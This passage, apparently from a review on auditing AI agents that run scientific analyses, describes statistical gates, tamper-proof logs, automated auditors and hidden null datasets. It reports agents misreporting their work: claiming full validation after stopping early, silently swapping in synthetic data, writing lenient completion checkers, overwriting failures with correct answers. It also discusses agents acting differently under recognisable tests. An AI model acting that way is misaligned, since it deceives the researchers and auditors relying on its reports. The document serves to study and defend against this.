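Sargsyan's system addresses both weaknesses. The agent writes code to improve a model, but a fixed program runs the permutation test on data the agent hasn't seen. Each hypothesis gets its own held-out data, so what the agent learned from one result can't influence the next test. The program also keeps an error budget. Each test uses some of the budget and each discovery adds to it, so the threshold becomes stricter during a long run of tests without a discovery.

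In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, testing each one at the 5% level gave a false discovery rate of 41%. The error budget reduced the rate to 1.1%, well below the 5% target, but it also reduced the share of true effects detected from 64% to 29%.

The budget works only if the p-values are valid. In a small experiment on wine data, a commonly used t-test gave three proposed improvements p-values below 0.0001, which would pass even the budget's strict thresholds. The t-test treated overlapping parts of the data as independent, and it gave false positives 37% of the time in a simulation with no real effect. The permutation test had a false-positive rate of 4.9% and gave the same three improvements p-values between 0.125 and 1. So a gate should run the statistical test itself instead of accepting a p-value from the agent. Sargsyan notes that the agent could still choose a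 weak baseline that any new model would beat. Also, the barrier that hides the test file is a separate component, and the main system doesn't use it yet.

### Combining rules with human review

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, an August 2026 system that relies on people to handle flaws that are hard to put into a rule. Before the analysis, a hashed "commitment card" records the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success and failure. Code checks each step the agent proposes. A review stage then accepts, qualifies, revises, blocks, rejects or defers each claim and records the reasons.

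The "qualified" label can be more informative than a pass or fail. One hypothesis was that connections between brain networks differ more in people with schizophrenia than connections within networks do. All 12 comparisons that used either of two ordinary correlation measures supported it, but none of the 12 that used the other two connectivity measures did. A 60% rule like CONFIRM's would classify this result as fragile. Brain Researcher recorded the claim as depending on the measure, which is more useful to someone planning the next study.

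The same case shows how automated review can fail. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over and counted every comparison with p < 0.05 as support, even when the effect ran in the wrong direction, which made support look nearly universal. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code and results. Chen and colleagues then added a rule that checks the direction and a warning whenever a general-purpose agent takes over. CONFIRM's plans already specify the direction, so its code would probably have caught this error. But somebody has to think of each rule, often after an error has been missed.

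Brain Researcher's review stage later made no errors on 16 invalid and five valid test claims. Because the test included so few invalid claims, the stage's true rate of accepting them could still be as high as 19%. Chen and colleagues assembled the test after adding the new direction check, and they say the test doesn't measure how often flawed claims pass review in real use.

### A gate for motif enrichment

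*CONFIRM* suggests that other fields could write their own gates, such as a check for batch effects in genomics. Motif enrichment would suit this approach, because code can build the backgrounds and decoys without help from the agent. An agent left to choose its own background may choose a poor one, as happened in one of POPPER's analyses. To test whether the DNA around the gene MAK16 has unusually many variants linked to immune traits, the agent compared it with 500 random regions of the same length. Trait-linked variants tend to lie near genes, and many random regions contain few genes, so length alone is a poor match. The smallest possible p-value with 500 random regions is 1/501, which converts to an e-value of 11.2, enough for this one comparison to validate the hypothesis at the 10% level. If the code had calculated the p-value as b/m, the result could have been zero, and the e-value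 infinite.

The following gates are an untested design. The analyst would set the numbers in the plan, and code would apply them after the agent finalized its settings.

| Gate | The finding passes if |
|---|---|
| Matched background | The motif is enriched against both GC-matched genomic sequences and a dinucleotide shuffle, and both backgrounds match the foreground in GC content and CpG frequency |
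| Search count | The p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of motifs and settings tried |
| Sufficient shuffles | The smallest possible p-value, 1/(m + 1), is well below that threshold |
| Decoy library | The false discovery rate estimated from hidden scrambled motifs is at most 10% |
| Null runs | No more than ten of 100 fake foregrounds yield any finding |
| Planted motif | The pipeline detects a known motif planted in 10% of the sequences |
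| Held-out data | The motif is also enriched on chromosomes the agent never saw |

Suppose the agent tests 166 motifs at three score thresholds, for a total of 498 tests. The significance threshold is then about 0.0001. Reaching it requires at least 9,959 shuffles, and with that number a motif passes only if no shuffle matches it. A limit of 100,000 shuffles would be more sensible, since it would allow up to nine matches.

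The decoy gate needs several decoys per motif. With one decoy each, a list of fewer than ten motifs could never meet the 10% limit. When code splits off the held-out data, it should keep recent copies of a gene on the same side, or the agent will in effect have seen some of the test sequences. If ten motifs reach the held-out test, each needs a p-value below 0.05/10, or 0.005.

The null runs fill the gap in CONFIRM by testing the whole pipeline on data without the pattern. None of these gates would have caught the misnamed Ikaros motif in the smell genes. To catch that error, the code would also have to mask the strongest motif and repeat the analysis, and a person would still have to decide which protein to name.

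Each gate also rejects some true findings. If a true motif has a 95% chance of passing each of seven independent gates, it has a 70% chance of passing them all.

### Do fixed rules block exploration?

Many discoveries begin with something nobody planned to look for. An agent restricted to a plan might miss them, and a strict gate might reject an early clue worth investigating further.

Gates can restrict what an agent reports without restricting what it explores. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template that commits researchers to their main tests while leaving room for exploration. CONFIRM's graded standards serve a similar purpose. In the comparison on 46 claims, Screen accepted 61% of the literature-supported claims and 40% of the unsupported ones, while Full accepted 48% and 13%. Screen's looser standard may be acceptable for choosing what to study next,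 but not for publishing a conclusion. The code should therefore attach the standard to each claim, so that the agent can't drop it from the summary.

Guo's simulations suggest that searching freely does little harm if the final test uses fresh data. Every candidate in the simulations lacked a real advantage on at least one of two required tests. A candidate fixed before the search used any evidence passed in 0.052% of trials. When the search used the evidence to pick the best of 64 variants and then tested that variant on the same evidence, the rate was 3.8%, or 73 times as high. Testing the selected variant on new data instead brought the rate back to 0.063%. All three rates were within the 5% limit of this very cautious test, but reusing the evidence caused nearly all of the increase.

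Brain Researcher followed this procedure when it explored how an AI model of the brain represents sounds. It compared many categories and noticed that speech and tool sounds became more alike in the model's later layers. The researcher approved this as a hypothesis and froze the analysis. The effect then appeared in all three new sets of recordings. It also appeared in three of four further sound collections, but the corrected test across those collections was inconclusive (p = 0.396).

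Fresh data aren't always available. A rare disease may have only one cohort, and the agent may already have searched all of it. Under a graded standard, the agent can still report what it found as exploratory, but it can't call the finding confirmed until someone collects more data.

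## Auditing whether the checks were run and whether they work

A gate protects the people who run it. A journal editor or a hospital usually receives only the finished report, in which an agent states that its negative control came out clean. Deciding whether to believe that takes an audit with three questions:

- Did the agent run the control it describes?
- Was it the right control for the claim?
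- How often does the agent report a finding in null data when it doesn't know that the data are null?

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, it may really have shuffled the labels, but shuffled them scan by scan when it should have kept each person's scans together.

### What the log must hold

A sentence in a report can't prove that a control took place, and neither can a script that might never have run. An auditor needs a log that the computing environment writes and the agent can't edit, with:

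- the exact code of every run, including versions the agent later overwrote
- the random seeds
- a hash of every input and output file
- the name and version of the model and of each software package
- every test, with its settings and result
- discarded results and crashed runs
- the time of each step

To verify a shuffle, the auditor repeats it on the original data with the logged seed, then compares the hash of the resulting file with the hash logged for the control's input. If the control's input has the same hash as the original data, the agent did not shuffle the data. If the agent shuffled the data in memory without saving a file, the auditor has to rerun the code instead.

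Discarded results matter because an agent can repeat a control until it passes. If an analysis produces a false finding in 60% of shuffled datasets, an agent that tries five shuffles still has a 92% chance of getting at least one clean result to report.

### What papers hide and logs reveal

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. They used a puzzle they had invented, so neither system could have seen it in training. In the puzzle, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

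One experiment examined how the systems choose which result to pursue and report. Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each of 20 projects, with the candidates in the same order from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores. Test data should play no part in the choice, so the systems should have kept picking the same candidate. The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from 0%. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. This amounts to p-hacking, although the cause is the design of the systems, which show test scores to the component that makes the choice.

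Readers of the papers also would not learn why the systems chose their datasets. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find four kinds of flaw. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. Half of the 200 projects for each flaw contained it:

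| Flaw | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage of test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. False alarms would still be a problem in practice. If one paper in ten were flawed, only about 22% of the papers it flagged would have the flaw. A stronger model might do better. The researchers inserted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

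*Science* reported on this same study in May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) reproduces the opening of the news report, which mentions the earlier preprint and describes the systems as "making up data" and p-hacking. In the preprint, Luo and colleagues describe the data problem more mildly. They found that the systems sometimes replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or synthetic one without disclosing this in the resulting paper. In one case, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. The researchers found no sign that either system had trained on test data or deliberately chosen flattering metrics.

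Developers of both systems accept that people must check the output. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*.

### Automated auditors and provenance records

Few people will read thousands of lines of logs, so some researchers are automating the work. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, which checks attempts to reproduce a published study. It turns the study into a contract that lists the required components, datasets, training settings and measures of success. After the run, it compares the results with the published ones, checks whether the code and logs fit the hypothesis, and searches the code for the required components.

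ABE-Ralph flagged 17 of 30 runs. In 16, the agent had stopped early while claiming a full validation. In six, it had silently reduced the protocol, and in five it had replaced the method itself. When one agent couldn't get a text generator to compile, it substituted a lookup of exact matches and still got the right scores. This may be why the check that compares the numbers helped least. Removing it lowered the framework's average quality score by 0.7 points out of 44.2, while removing the check of code and logs against the hypothesis lowered it by 5.5.

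The framework produced these scores itself, and the main text doesn't compare its flags with human judgements, so its rates of missed flaws and false alarms are unknown. The framework also needs a published study to compare against. A new discovery doesn't have one, but a frozen analysis plan could take its place. For a permutation test, the plan could fix the number of shuffles, the groups to shuffle within, and the function that both the real run and the control must call. An agent that cut 100,000 shuffles to 1,000 to save time would then fail the audit.

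Commercial tools have started to keep such records. Anthropic released Claude Science, an application for data analysis, in June 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, each saved version of a file comes with the conversation, a script, a log of every command, the list of installed packages and any findings from an automated reviewer. Anthropic advises users to trust the log if it disagrees with the script.

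This record is close to what an auditor needs, but it has gaps. Files that Claude doesn't save into the project disappear a few hours after the session, so the output of an abandoned control may be lost even if the command remains in the log. Users can also permanently delete saved files, and everything is stored on their own computer. The record therefore helps an honest researcher retrace an analysis, but an outsider can't use it to confirm that nothing is missing.

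The automated reviewer rereads Claude's responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the execution record, looking for problems such as "a result reported as computed when nothing ran" (Anthropic, *The reviewer*). This can establish whether a control was run, but not whether it was a good one. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* reports that scientists praised many of the tool's features but thought its reasoning needed work.

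### When the report does not match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether agents' papers match their work. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with the original code and data and no time limit. An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, then checked the 135 resulting papers against the code and logs.

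Of these, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons, which often overlapped, were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent hadn't done (68). In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development. The instructions had listed the records each agent had to keep, such as a time-stamped plan and a record of attempted work, but 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records.

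Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. The completion checker it wrote next took the list of experiments from that script, so it counted 41 of 41 runs as complete while four planned runs were missing. An agent could lose a negative control in the same way, so the auditor should compare the log with the frozen plan rather than with a list the agent made later.

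The figure of 114 depends on the judge and on a strict rule that a single failed item fails the whole paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second judge, based on another company's model, passed twice as many of 30 sampled papers as the official judge, GPT-6-Astra. Both judges ranked the agents, grouped by vendor, in the same order. GPT-6-Astra was also the agent with the most passes, 11 of 15, but the second judge's ranking suggests that favouritism doesn't explain its lead. Six of the nine agents had no passes.

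Alfaqeeh and colleagues also manually traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers to see whether the agents had invented their numbers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed claims.

This kind of error could easily affect a negative control. An agent might run a control on an early version of its analysis, get a clean result, change the analysis and report the old control result beside the new finding. That result would be real and easy to find in the files, but it wouldn't show whether the final analysis passes the control. The auditor has to confirm that the control and the finding came from the same version of the code.

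Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks whether the text around a number points to the right source, using nearby wrong values as decoys. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 (92%) traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were traceable too. An auditor can use it to reduce manual checking, but shouldn't treat an uncertified number as false.

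### What reviewers catch

Deciding whether a control was the right one takes more judgement. In a twelve-week experiment, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies with code and data, and reviewed each other's work. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates the experiment's preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, to November 2026. Maier (2026) describes the results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

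One laboratory's agents founded a journal. Its referees, which read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". This would penalize honest researchers, since an agent that reports a failed control invites an objection it might have avoided by leaving the control out.

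Reading the code worked much better. When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer significant.

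A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts that ran on the submitted data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%). Because even major criticisms often did not overturn the conclusion, a reviewer who suspects that an analysis used the wrong null model should run the better one and check whether the finding still holds.

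Agents were weaker at interpreting results, even when the numbers were correct. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. An agent that reasons this way will take a null result from a control with too little data as proof that its method is sound. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots, so several approving reviews may be little more informative than one.

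Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. That claim needs caution because the ratings came from two Gemini models that read only the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory. The study also included a negative control that gave AI judges text with its words scrambled, and all 21 text-only judges tested this way failed.

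The auditor can test the control itself by adding a known flaw to the analysis and running the control again. In a motif study, for example, the auditor could replace the background with DNA that has fewer Gs and Cs. If the control still passes, it can't detect that flaw, however carefully the agent ran it.

### Hidden null datasets and planted signals

An agent may follow every rule during a recognizable test or when the data are obviously shuffled. An auditor can measure how often the agent reports false findings in normal use by mixing null datasets with its ordinary jobs and keeping a private record of which datasets are null.

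Physicists have done something similar with a planted signal. LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, let a small team secretly add fake signals to its data. In September 2010, its researchers noticed what looked like two dense objects spiralling into each other. They spent months analyzing it and drafted a paper. To estimate how often chance would produce such an event, they shifted one detector's record in time against another's, which removes any real coincidence between them, and got about once in 7,000 years. In March 2011, the team opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake. The exercise showed that the whole collaboration, from software to committees, could find a signal and judge it correctly.

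In a different kind of hidden test, Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so a legitimate method could hardly score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above 97% in four of 20 runs, including three perfect scores. It had used smaller or synthetic datasets instead of the ones supplied.

For null datasets, the main practical question is how many the auditor needs. If an agent's false-positive rate is p, the chance that it reports nothing in n independent null datasets is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 0.05 and solves for p:

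p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 60 null datasets produce no false findings, the upper limit on the false-finding rate is about 3/60, or 5% (4.9% exactly). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 null datasets with no false findings.

A sound agent can easily fail this audit, however. If its true rate is 1%, it has a 45% chance of at least one false finding in 60 datasets. One false finding raises the upper limit to about 7.7%. Using more datasets and allowing a few false findings is fairer to good agents and just as strict with bad ones:

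| Null datasets | False findings allowed | Passes if the true rate is 1% | Passes if it is 2% | Passes if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% | 5% |

The auditor has to set the number of datasets and the limit for passing beforehand. Adding datasets after a failure until the agent passes would be p-hacking the audit. The datasets should also come from many different studies, because 60 shuffles of one spreadsheet show only how the agent behaves on that spreadsheet.

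### Nulls that an agent cannot recognize

An agent may notice if the auditor shuffles every column, as Rewolinski and colleagues did. Shuffling only the supposed cause is less obvious but may still leave clues. In medical records, for instance, some women would be listed as taking a drug for prostate cancer.

An auditor can avoid this by leaving the treatment alone and generating a new outcome:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from age, health and the other background variables, but not from the treatment.
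2. Use the model to draw a new outcome for each patient, including random variation.
3. Replace the real outcomes with the new ones and give the dataset to the agent.

The treatment now has no effect, but treated patients may still do better because they were healthier to begin with. An agent that doesn't adjust for health will report a benefit. Unlike a shuffled dataset, this one therefore tests for bias as well as chance. The auditor should make sure that the file includes the variables needed for a proper adjustment, because without them even a perfect analysis could fail.

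The auditor should also check that the nulls are hard to spot. One way is to give a separate copy of the agent 40 datasets, half of them null, and ask it which are null. Each dataset should have either the treatment or the outcome removed, so that the copy can't use the effect itself to tell. Guessing would get about 20 right. If the copy gets 30 or more right, which would happen by guessing only about once in 900 attempts, the nulls contain clues and the auditor has to rebuild them.

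An agent that never reports anything would score perfectly on null datasets alone, so the auditor should also plant effects of several sizes in otherwise null data. If the agent finds 48 of 60 planted effects, its detection rate is probably between 68% and 88%. The auditor can then run a conventional test on the same datasets to see whether the agent missed effects it should have found.

Planted signals need careful records, because one could otherwise be published as a real discovery. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, its researchers had to rule out another secretly planted signal before they could accept the detection.

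### Who could require an audit

No journal, funder or medicines regulator appears to require hidden null datasets for AI-run analyses or a log of everything an agent tried. Existing rules partly cover these safeguards.

Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose their use of AI and holds humans responsible for the work, but it doesn't ask for an agent's logs. The American Economic Association requires authors to supply data and code, and its data editor checks that they reproduce the published results. That check can't reveal models that an agent fitted and then deleted.

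Torres reports that MoltJournal, an experimental venue for AI agents, records every submission, review and decision in a public log. Readers can therefore inspect the reviewing, but not necessarily the analysis.

The US National Institutes of Health has required grant applicants since 2023 to plan how they will share their data. Its definition of scientific data excludes laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses, the records that would show what an agent tried and dropped.

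Medicines regulators come closest to requiring such audits. International guidelines for clinical trials call for the analysis plan to be final before anyone learns which patients received which treatment. US rules on electronic records require time-stamped audit trails that preserve earlier entries when someone changes them. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI in drug applications, which recommends that companies show a model is credible for its particular use. A company could offer hidden null runs as evidence, but the draft doesn't call for them.

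Negative controls are mostly optional. For studies based on health records, the methods guide of ENCePP, a research network coordinated by the European Medicines Agency, describes them as a way to detect bias but doesn't require them.

Journals could start asking for logs now, since the agent's software can produce them automatically. Journals are less suited to measuring false-positive rates, because each receives only a few analyses from any one setup and can't add null datasets to an author's work. A funder or regulator could pay an independent laboratory to test widely used agents in each field, publish the rates of false findings and missed effects, and repeat the tests whenever an agent's model changes.
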